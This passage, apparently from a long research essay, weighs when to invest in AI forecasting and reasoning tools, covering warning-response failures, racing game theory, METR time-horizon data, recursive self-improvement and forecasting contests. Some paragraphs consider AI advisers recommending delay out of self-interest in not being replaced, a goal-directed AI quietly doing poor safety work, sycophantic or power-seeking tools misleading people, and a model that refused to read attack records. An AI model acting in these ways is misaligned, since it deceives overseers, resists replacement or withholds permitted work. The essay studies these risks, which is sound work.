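Governments were harder to persuade. The commentator Alberto reports in a newsletter, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that Trump rejected the September proposal by saying that whoever wins AI wins, and that Xi called it a "Cold War playbook". A Chinese state newspaper described it as an attempt to protect American dominance. Trump's objection is about the gains from winning, so an accurate forecast of the danger might at least have weighed against it. The Chinese objection is about Amodei's motives, and a forecast from an American company would have raised the same suspicion.

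### Warnings that nobody acted on

Scholars of military intelligence have debated the same question for decades. In his classic 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts examined the best-known surprise attacks and concluded that the decisive mistakes were made most often by the leaders who received the analysis, sometimes by the analysts, and seldom by the people who gathered the information. Evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous, and busy leaders interpret it through what they already believe. Betts also doubted the obvious remedies. Analysts who warn more readily raise more false alarms, and leaders learn to ignore their warnings.

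The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 involved both kinds of failure. Israel had mobilised some of its forces that spring, fearing an Egyptian attack that never came. In the autumn its intelligence chiefs explained away the troops gathering at the border, and for days its leaders misread the evidence. Early on 6 October the government received a firm warning that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. Prime Minister Golda Meir approved a large call-up of reserves but refused the army's request to strike first, largely because she expected to need American help and did not want Israel to appear to have started the war. The warning changed some of what Israel did, but political concerns still kept it from striking first.

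In a 1997 report for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, Alexander George and Jane Holl called this gap the warning-response problem. They noted that leaders may resist a warning because accepting it would force them to make a decision with serious drawbacks. This resembles Anthropic's difficulty with its own thresholds. 80,000 Hours gives two civilian examples, the decades in which institutions ignored climate scientists and the weak response to early warnings about COVID-19. It accepts that people often recognise a problem and still fail to act or coordinate.

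Histories of failure overstate the pattern because they leave out the attacks that warnings prevented. Erik Dahl tried to correct for this in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) by comparing successful attacks with ones the authorities stopped. He found that broad strategic warnings rarely led to action, while specific warnings did if leaders were willing to listen. By that standard, "this model will exceed its authority in 3% of long tasks" is a better warning than "AI takeover is 10% likely". OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September over a specific concern.

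### When better knowledge changes the incentives

The two views overlap, because what people gain by racing depends partly on what they believe, including about each other. In this example with invented numbers, two companies must each decide whether to slow down or race, and the table gives the value of each outcome to one of them. In the last column, both companies have accepted a forecast that any company that races has a 30% chance of losing everything.

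| Outcome for one company | Value at first | Value once both accept the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 4 |
| It races while its rival slows down | 5 | 3.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1.4 |
| It slows down while its rival races | 0 | 0 |

At first, racing gives a company a better result whatever its rival does (5 against 4 if the rival slows down, 2 against 0 if it races). This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance about the rival would not change the decision. Once both companies accept the forecast, each does better by matching the other's choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. A company should now slow down if it thinks its rival is at least 74% likely to do the same. If it accepts the forecast but thinks there is only an even chance that its rival does, it will race, although both may privately prefer to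 slow down. A forecast that each side trusts, and knows the other trusts, can therefore change the decision even when neither side learns anything new from it.

The forecast changes the game only if the danger falls on whoever races. A leader who expects others to bear the harm still faces the game in the first column. Coordinating a slowdown is also harder with more companies. If each of four rivals is independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all four do is about 66%, which is below the threshold. Accurate information can also make things worse if it shows that a rival intends to race.

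Reasoning tools might therefore supply any of three things, each requiring a different kind of tool. The simplest is a new fact, such as whose agents are carrying out an attack. Forecasting and evidence tools are best suited to supplying facts, and a new fact helps most when the person who learns it can act on it alone.

Parties may fail to agree on a fact even when the evidence is public, because each doubts it or doubts that others accept it. A tool can help here only if the parties trusted it before they had a stake in the answer, so the years that Finnveden thinks it takes to build a reputation matter most for this use. Public statements can also help. Axios reported that in July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he agreed with Amodei's September essay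 and said OpenAI had been discussing the matter for weeks. Anthropic could use these statements to better judge how seriously its main rival took the idea.

It is harder still for each side to prove to its rival that it really is slowing down. James Fearon, a political scientist whom 80,000 Hours cites, argues that many wars happen because leaders struggle to share information honestly and commit to a bargain. Better reasoning removes neither difficulty, since a rival's promise may be false however carefully one thinks about it. Access does help, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. 80,000 Hours proposes AI systems that monitor compliance, and "structured transparency", which would let each side check for a specific threat without seeing everything else.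 It classes these as coordination tools, separate from epistemic ones.

Anthropic's new policy depends on knowledge of this sort more than the old one did. An appendix, still in the July 2026 version, lists two situations in which the company would delay a model able to automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. One is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor close to having one can show that its risks are contained, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. The first requires a forecast of rivals' progress, and the second requires proof from the rivals themselves. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It would also judge the evidence itself, and could end the delay once it no longer believed it had a significant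 lead. Even so, a tool that settled these questions would restore part of the promise the company dropped.

Premise 2 therefore still holds, but more weakly than Finnveden's estimate suggests. New facts did change decisions in 2026. But for the largest decision, whether to slow the whole field, the participants mostly lacked agreement and proof, which a private forecasting tool inside one company would not provide.

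### Advisers that recommend waiting

The researcher Ben Goldhaber has proposed a more ambitious use of AI advice, in which AI systems analyse policy for people across society, simulate the results of a decision and recommend what to do. If present choices were likely to lead to an uncontrolled intelligence explosion (AI improving AI faster than people can manage), a system that reasoned well should notice and advise against those choices. If enough people justifiably trusted the advice, they could use it to coordinate. Goldhaber assumes that the advisers would be powerful but not superhuman, and either reasonably well aligned or built as narrow tools.

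Good advice matters to the timing argument because it could lengthen the critical period. A tool that persuaded people to wait would give every later tool more time. But people would have to be using and trusting it before the feedback loop sped up, so this proposal depends on an early start more than any other use of epistemic AI does.

But humans have already given this advice. Amodei and more than a thousand employees warned about uncontrolled self-improvement in 2026, and the two most powerful governments were not persuaded at first. An AI adviser might do better if leaders in each country had consulted it for years on other subjects and found it reliable. But if an American company had built it, Beijing could still dismiss its advice as it dismissed Amodei's. David Mannheim, another writer on AI risk, has argued that an AI system would have its own reason to oppose building successors,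 because they would replace it. A recommendation to wait could therefore come from self-interest as easily as from good judgement, and users would need a way to tell which.

Goldhaber lists three ways his own proposal could fail. First, developers have an incentive to train their systems not to express concern about AI development. Second, advisers may be sycophantic. He compares a good adviser to a doctor, who serves the patient's health rather than the patient's wishes and also has duties to the public. Third, different people may rely on systems with different attitudes to risk, so that cautious groups slow down while others race ahead. Goldhaber says this would turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. As a remedy, he proposes shared arrangements around the models, such as structured debate or a common body of knowledge that every adviser draws on, and tests of whether a system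 has good habits of reasoning.

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, objected that current AI systems lag in the abilities needed to advise on whether to allow an intelligence explosion. They learn from data much less efficiently than people do, and make up for it by training on enormous amounts. They can therefore surpass people in games, mathematics and coding, where feedback is plentiful, but do worse than people in philosophy and long-range strategy, where it is scarce. Making AI learn as efficiently as humans might improve these abilities, but Dai sees a danger in that too, because it would make AI more capable at everything. He asked how people working on good reasoning could avoid succeeding before the world was ready in other areas, such as alignment.

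Goldhaber agreed with much of this. He replied that judgement would improve faster than general capability only if somebody changed how AI learns, invested heavily in collecting data and feedback on difficult, unclear questions, or built extensive scaffolds around models with uneven abilities. He was enthusiastic about collecting data but had no examples ready of what that would look like. For scaffolds, he pointed to a competition that might produce early prototypes. He also thinks scaffolds carry less risk of making the underlying models more capable, which partly answers Dai's worry about succeeding too soon.

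## How do timelines and takeoff speed change the value of early investment?

Dai worried that work on good reasoning might succeed too soon, while most people who work on epistemic AI worry that it will succeed too late. Which worry is better founded depends on when the critical period starts and how long it lasts. Premises 4 and 5, that work done now brings a lasting gain and that waiting for stronger AI would not be better, depend on the same two things. The philosopher Toby Ord examined the general form of both premises in July 2014, almost ten years before Finnveden's first list of projects.

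### Reasons to start early and a reason to wait

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord gives one main reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further off a problem is, the harder it is to see which part of it will matter. People who start early may work on the wrong risk, solve a problem that others would have solved anyway, or struggle with something that later tools will make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

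People building epistemic AI have the same difficulty over shorter periods. In July 2026 Hugging Face needed a model that would read records of an attack without refusing. A team that had spent 2024 on a scenario planner could hardly have foreseen this need and would have had little to offer. Ord's point about later tools also matters more now than it did in 2014. If AI comes to do most software work, almost any program written today will be easy to rewrite.

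Some work is worth more the earlier people do it. One example is course setting, which means finding out that a field is going the wrong way and redirecting it. If officials tried a good forecasting tool this year and it didn't change their decisions, funders could move their money to tools for verifying agreements while there was still time to build them. Another example is what Ord calls self-improvement, meaning any lasting increase in a person's or organisation's abilities that needs little upkeep. An agency that learns to write down its predictions and score them can keep that habit when it changes AI models. Skill with one product's menus would not count, because the product will change.

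Growing a field could multiply effort the most. Ord guessed that an hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause could very well produce a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Growth also takes years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which many of these researchers belong to, at 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, a field would be 1.2 to 1.6 times its present size after two years and 2.6 to 9.3 times after ten. A field as small as epistemic AI might grow faster for a while, but if the critical period began in 2028, recruits would have little time to learn the work and recruit others.

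Ord was least sure about serial depth, the need to finish one stage of a job before starting the next, but it may be the strongest reason to start work on epistemic AI early. Nobody can score a forecast about December 2027 until that month arrives. Developers can test a forecaster on past events, but they have to be certain that its training data did not reveal the outcomes. Building a three-year record of live predictions takes three years, even if AI labour suddenly becomes abundant.

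Ord wrote when surveys of experts put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, so he recommended building up people, money and influence first and leaving most research on particular risks for later decades. If the critical period may be only a few years away, growth has less time to compound and the problem is easier to see, and both are reasons to work directly on tools. The prospect of automated research is a reason to wait, at least for anything that AI will soon do easily. On balance, the effects Ord described support starting now on track records, habits and relationships, but give much weaker support to writing software early.

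### A model of the lag

A hypothetical example helps in weighing Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's claims that small speed-ups can change the order in which capabilities arrive and that even a gain that fades can be worth having. Suppose important decisions are spread evenly over the W months after general AI capability first becomes sufficient for some reasoning tool, and the right people begin to use and trust the tool L months into that period. The tool can then inform a share of those decisions equal to max(0, 1 − L/W), the fraction of the period that remains.

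The table compares a default lag of 12 months with a lag of six months, which early work might achieve. The last column gives the share for a tool that is already almost in use, with a lag of one month. The table is an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs.

| Length of the period (W) | Share informed, 12-month lag | Share informed, 6-month lag | Gain from halving the lag | Share informed, 1-month lag |
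|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 98% |
| 24 months | 50% | 75% | 25 points | 96% |
| 12 months | 0% | 50% | 50 points | 92% |
| 8 months | 0% | 25% | 25 points | 88% |
| 6 months | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 83% |

Cutting the lag from 12 months to six makes a difference only to decisions made between month 6 and month 12, so the gain is the share of decisions that fall in that window. That share is a tenth if the period lasts five years and half if it lasts 12 months. It shrinks in shorter periods because the decisions end before month 12. The gain is therefore largest when the period is about as long as the default lag. If the period lasts six months or less, as in the fastest takeoffs, the shorter lag achieves nothing, and only a tool that people already use can help.

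This also shows why a fading gain can matter. The head start ends at month 12, when the tool would have been in use anyway, but by then the tool has already informed decisions.

The result changes if decisions bunch together. If they are frequent at first and then steadily thin out to nothing, halving the lag gains only 25 points in a 12-month period, because many decisions happen before even the faster tool arrives. The largest gain, 33 points, then comes in a period of about 18 months. If decisions start slowly and become steadily more frequent, the gain in a 12-month period rises to 75 points. In a five-year period it shrinks to about three, because even the slower tool arrives before most of the decisions. Both patterns are possible, since the choice to hand research over to AI systems would probably come early and the choices about how to control much stronger systems would come later.

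Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also explain why early investment might barely change the lag. A charity that pays for a tool may only displace what a company would have spent, and the tool may soon be obsolete. But they add that the market might take a year or two to adjust, which is as long as the whole period in most rows of the table. They also suggest working where displacement and obsolescence are least likely, on tools that few customers will pay for and on tasks that need human participation.

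### What six months costs in capability

A lag also means that people use older AI capabilities to make decisions about newer ones. Capabilities are usually measured by time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and more recent measurements suggest about every four. Over a six-month lag, the time horizon of frontier systems would grow by a factor of about 1.8 at the seven-month rate and about 2.8 at the four-month rate. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which would make the factor 3.2, but expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

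How fast AI time horizons double determines whether speeding up a tool gets it into use before a dangerous ability arrives. Suppose a good reasoning tool becomes possible at some time horizon, and a dangerous ability becomes possible at twice that horizon. If horizons double every four months, the dangerous ability becomes possible four months after the tool does. A tool that takes six months to come into use would then be two months too late, but cutting that lag to three months would put it in use a month early. If horizons double every seven months, the six-month lag is already short enough, and the extra work would not change the order.

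However, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's daily work. The human times came from skilled people who knew little about the particular project, much like new employees, and the tasks had clear goals that a program could check. By August 2026, METR was also warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its test had too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

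In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The stable doubling time is reassuring for the arithmetic above, which doesn't use the horizons. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would also affect the doubling time.

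Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Outside that range, difficulty rose with length in a nearly regular way, so at the task lengths that matter now, a 2.8-fold increase in length should add roughly the same difficulty from one year to the next.

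A larger problem for epistemic AI is that the measure covers the wrong kind of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the new AI tests designed by models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding which questions to ask and which arguments are good is a large part of what a reasoning tool is for, so the capability such tools need may be growing more slowly than the headline figure suggests.

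### How long the period might last

Nobody can observe W in advance, but it depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the feedback loop in AI research would keep progress accelerating, even without more staff or computing power, if the product of three quantities is greater than one.

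The first quantity is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. The second is how much AI capability rises when algorithms improve. They put it at about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third is how much research effort a more capable model adds, and it has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% for each point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research more than about 15% more productive.

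The estimate for recent years falls short of this. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up, and its models had gained 16 points over roughly that time, which works out to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably exaggerated, which would make the true figure lower, but they also think the return per point has been rising. They conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself in September 2026, but that their model does not rule it out in the near future.

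Seven weeks later METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for the company's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. People still controlled the research and used the models mainly as assistants. Staff with access to the strongest internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

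Cunningham's method can be used to roughly interpret that last figure. If the newer model scores about 4.5 points above Mythos 5, a doubling of productivity is a gain of 15% per point, and if the gap is smaller, the gain per point is larger. So the reports might put Anthropic near or over the threshold. But they come from informal polls, and research as a whole speeds up less than researchers do, because experiments also need computing power.

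Outsiders also can't easily check METR's conclusion. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. He already expected rapid progress, but he points out that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

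The evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite its report that the share of research compute going to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. But the writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is improving more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. He looked at the length of research task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time inside the company. Between June and October, that length grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a scenario of how automated research could lead quickly to superintelligence. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to mark them. His evidence and METR's are compatible if AI is speeding up the measurable parts of research while people still do the messy parts. The speed-up would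 then last only until the measurable parts run out.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a "growth spurt" would end. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut the total computing power needed by 45%, and making it infinitely efficient would cut the total by only half. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Shortages of chips or data could have a similar effect. A spurt followed by a stall would split the critical period in two, and a tool that missed the first part might still be ready for the second.

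Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has studied how large the effect could be if no bottleneck stops it. In a 2025 paper, he and Thomas Houlden guessed that once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. In a year containing three years of progress, a six-month lag would lose as much capability as an 18-month lag does at the ordinary pace. If task length ordinarily doubles every four months, the six-month lag would mean a factor of about 23 in task length instead of 2.8. Davidson and other co-authors have since modelled slower loops, in which AI companies use their growing revenue to buy more chips and data. If those loops drove most of the acceleration, W would be much longer.

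Earlier forecasts of an acceleration were modest. In August 2025, according to Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have outstanding prediction records, gave 8%. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that AI improving itself probably would not set off an explosion. METR's November report came after both views and is a reason to raise these estimates, though a doubling at one company falls well short of a lasting tripling.

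Someone with no idea which row of the table is right might give each an equal chance. On those odds, cutting the lag from 12 months to six lets the tools inform an extra 22% of decisions on average, and cutting it to one month raises that to an extra 65%. Cutting the last few months of lag is worth more than cutting the first few, because in the shortest periods only cutting those last months helps. This would favour getting one or two tools into regular use over having many half ready.

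### The sweet spot

The usefulness of the tools depends on how capable AI systems are, as well as on how long the period lasts. In his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to help greatly with safety research, judging risks and holding back dangerous development, but cannot yet overpower humanity given existing defences. He suggests doing as much of this work as possible while AI is in that range, and using some of its labour to strengthen the defences, which would widen the range.

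Carlsmith doubts that people can rely on a sweet spot in which AI can do excellent safety research but is not yet dangerous. AI may already be dangerous by the time it can do such research. Even if the sweet spot exists, a fast takeoff could end it before anyone has done much, or companies could spend nearly all of their AI labour on making better AI. People also have to be able to tell good safety work from bad. An AI system with goals of its own might work hard on making AI more capable and quietly do poor work on safety.

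A reasoning tool that arrives late therefore loses more value than the table suggests. A tool that arrives in the tenth month of a takeoff misses the earlier decisions, and it may run on a model whose advice people can no longer check. Decisions made after the sweet spot ends should count towards W only if users have kept an older system that they understand.

METR's tests of judgement are relevant to Carlsmith's first doubt. Cunningham and colleagues think that an acceleration in "narrow" abilities, such as programming and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a general one. AI might then be able to speed up its own development before it can give good advice. The first decisions of the critical period would come before AI was generally capable enough for the tools, so shortening the lag would not help with those decisions. Work that improves models' judgement could help, such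 as collecting the data and feedback that Goldhaber wanted.

### When the period might begin

Timelines matter because a tool may become possible well before the critical period starts. Suppose models become good enough for a certain tool six months before the important decisions begin, and those decisions take six months. With the default 12-month lag, the tool arrives as the last decision ends. Halving the lag makes it arrive in time for all of them, a gain of 100 points, compared with none in the table's last row. But if the tool becomes possible a year before the decisions begin, it arrives in time even with the default lag, so early work gains nothing.

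Long timelines therefore strengthen the redundancy objection for any tool that today's models could already support. Forethought agrees that longer timelines would give governments and companies years to get used to AI, which could improve their decisions. It also expects later takeoffs to be slower, partly because whatever makes AI hard to improve would both delay the takeoff and slow it down. The default lag matters most when automated research arrives soon and fast, which is also when there is least time to shorten it. Extra time shortens the lag only if somebody is building the tool and trying to get people to use it.

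Forecasts of the date differ widely. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, written in March 2026, collects several other forecasts and gives his own, for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned and fast enough to double the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between three and 100 years after he wrote. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and helped to write *AI 2027*, is known for very short timelines, but at that time he gave only a 27% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028, the year he thought most likely. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his median for AI that could do all remote work.

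Ord concludes that planners should take the whole range of AI timelines seriously. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect, from planning to being widely read. Ord thinks there is about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A forecasting service that needs five years to build a reputation would also keep 80% on Ord's timeline, but less than half on Kokotajlo's, because his median is less than five years away. A project that could be several times as valuable as the alternatives would still be worth choosing after either discount. Ord guesses that when somebody's best option takes five to ten years to have its effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

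The Forethought note on leverage reaches a similar answer by asking where extra effort does the most good. It finds that people who can work directly on preventing an AI takeover should concentrate on the shorter end of a two-to-ten-year range of timelines, because there won't be time to train many others. Funders have more influence at the longer end, when there are more projects to fund. The note classes better public reasoning as a way to improve the future if humanity keeps control, and expects that kind of work to matter most if automated research is more than ten years away. By this reasoning, a tool to help a company judge a new model is urgent, while a fact-checker for the general public could take longer. Forethought describes the note as rough and says it has limited confidence in the conclusions.

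The plan to save money and spend it all when automated research begins depends on knowing when it has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development as a chain of generations, each of which helps to build the next. It finds that improvements can start to amplify one another before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can also be rapid without this amplification. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate a speed-up that had been going on for about a year. A funder waiting for a clear signal could easily lose several months, and each month of delay in a 12-month period loses about eight points.

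## Will ordinary progress in AI models deliver good reasoning tools in time?

According to the redundancy objection, a funder who misses the start of the critical period loses little because good reasoning tools will arrive anyway. The objection concerns whether the tools will exist in time, which is one half of premise 3, and not whether people will use and trust them. It is stronger now than when Finnveden first wrote about the subject, because in 2026 AI forecasters roughly matched the best human forecasters, which almost nobody had expected a year earlier.

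### Three reasons to expect the tools anyway

The first reason takes its name from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argued that general methods using more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods with researchers' own knowledge of a subject built in, for example in chess, Go and speech recognition. By this argument, a team working on epistemic AI could spend two years teaching a model to weigh evidence, only for a larger model to do it better without the teaching.

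Forecasting tournaments have tested how much AI tools gain from better models. Metaculus, a website where people predict events and are scored for accuracy, has run regular contests for AI forecasters ("bots") since 2024. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, the underlying model made the biggest difference in the first four contests. Simple bots that put each question to a leading model finished in the top five, and no amount of prompting raised a weaker model to that level. Scaffolds began to matter only in autumn 2025, after nearly everyone had switched to the leading models. The five best scaffolded bots then beat the same models without scaffolds by 5 to 11 points per question. The models were gaining about 0.9 points a month without scaffolds, so a good scaffold added about as much as nine months of model progress.

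In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised forecasters. A lead of six to nine months matters little over a decade but, as the model of the lag showed, it matters a great deal in a critical period of about a year. The lead also seems to take little work to get. In the autumn 2025 contest, the time people spent building a bot had almost no correlation with its score, although everyone who reported more than 80 hours won some prize money. So the bitter lesson is a strong argument against spending years on an elaborate system, but a much weaker one against paying a few people to adapt a simple system whenever a better model appears.

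The next reason is commercial. A forecast from a group of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch delivers one in about ten minutes for a few dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A founder of another start-up, Preseen, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are the quickest buyers. A third firm, Mantic, has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for how regulation of its industry might develop.

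80,000 Hours replies that companies have much less reason to build forecasters for subjects outside finance, or tools for reasoning about ethics. The point about forecasting looks weaker now, because these systems run on general language models. The same bot can forecast oil prices, disease outbreaks and laws on data centres, so investors who pay for the oil forecasts help to pay for the others. The point about ethics still holds, and it applies more widely, because customers can only pay for quality that they can recognise. A hedge fund learns within weeks whether its forecasts made money, but an official who asks whether a company's safety plan is sound may not learn the answer for years, if ever.

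The last reason is that automated research would make the tools cheap to build. If AI systems can do the work of a software team, a tool that would once have taken ten engineers a year might need a few days and a large computing bill. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden accept this and expect that anyone willing to spend enough on computing could build strong tools quickly.

Proponents of early work have two answers. First, 80,000 Hours expects the leading models to become excellent at these tasks eventually, but warns that the tools might appear only after AGI (AI able to match people at most intellectual work) arrives, when it could be too late to prevent a catastrophe. The second answer is close to Dai's point that AI learns best where feedback is plentiful. If that is right, automated research would produce excellent tools for some purposes and flattering or misleading ones for others.

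### What will hold the tools back

In an April 2026 article for Forethought, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden describe how the main obstacle has changed. In 2024, the models were not good enough. By 2026, many useful tools could have run on existing models, but few people had put in the effort to build them. Once AI does most of the building, three other constraints will matter more than effort.

Computing power will matter because automated developers need it to think, run experiments and perhaps train special models, which gives rich organisations an advantage. Adoption and trust will matter because a tool helps only if the right people rely on it. Developers will also need ground truth, an independent way to tell better answers from worse ones. AI became good at programming partly because running code shows whether it works, and forecasters can check their predictions against what happens.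 Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a new way of framing a question makes it clearer or only seems to.

Even without ground truth, a model that makes generally sensible judgements can be a useful tool. Making it excellent is harder. Developers could ask people to judge its answers, but human judges become relatively more expensive as the rest of development becomes cheaper. They could ask other AI systems to judge, but they would need a reason to think the judges' small errors will shrink rather than grow from one generation to the next.

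If developers continue anyway, they may produce what Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden call epistemic misalignment, in which powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. Training a tool hard on a measure that differs slightly from the truth is enough to cause this, even if the tool has no hidden aim.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose people score a tool's answers, and each score is the sum of how accurate the answer is and how convincing it sounds. Suppose also that these two qualities are unrelated and each follows a bell curve. When developers pick the highest-scoring answers, the fraction of the gain in score that comes from accuracy equals accuracy's share of the variance in scores. If the two qualities vary equally, that fraction is half. If the standard deviation of convincingness is three times that of accuracy, the fraction is only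 a tenth, because the variances are in the ratio of nine to one. If, in addition, convincing answers tend to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.5), accuracy falls by about 7 points for every 100 points the score rises. Scores rise in all three cases, so the tool would seem to the scorers to be improving.

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden's example is the treatment of digital minds, where a subtly wrong theory of consciousness could lead people to hand the future to systems that feel nothing. If the systems also sought power, they might deliberately mislead people about anything they couldn't check.

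Progress on checkable tasks may still carry over to less checkable ones, since models have become better at parts of programming that no automatic test covers, such as writing code that other people can read. Human experts also give advice that nobody scores, and many of them are poor judges. But if one expert misleads a minister, other ministers may have better experts, while a single model could give the same wrong answer to all of them. The evidence on whether reasoning carries over from checkable work to other work differs a great deal between kinds of tool.

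### Forecasts a few months ahead

Metaculus compares a team of its best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In the contest that ran from 7 January to 15 April, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, and the professionals forecast some of the same ones (Metaculus, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* gives the scores since 2024 (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The scale is logarithmic, so a score of −20 on a yes-or-no question means that the bots' probability for what actually happened was about 18% lower than the professionals', for example 49% instead of 60%.

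| Contest | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots were falling behind the professionals until mid-2025, then caught up within a year, but they have not clearly passed them. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score, which is consistent with a modest lead for either side. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A customer who picked an AI forecaster at random would do much worse than one who knew which had good records.

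ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides similar evidence, but its results are harder to interpret. Half of its questions come from regularly published data such as share prices and economic statistics, and the other half from prediction platforms. The Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from prediction platforms, a first for an AI system. The Institute acknowledges that the human forecasts date from 2024, so it has to estimate how those people would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

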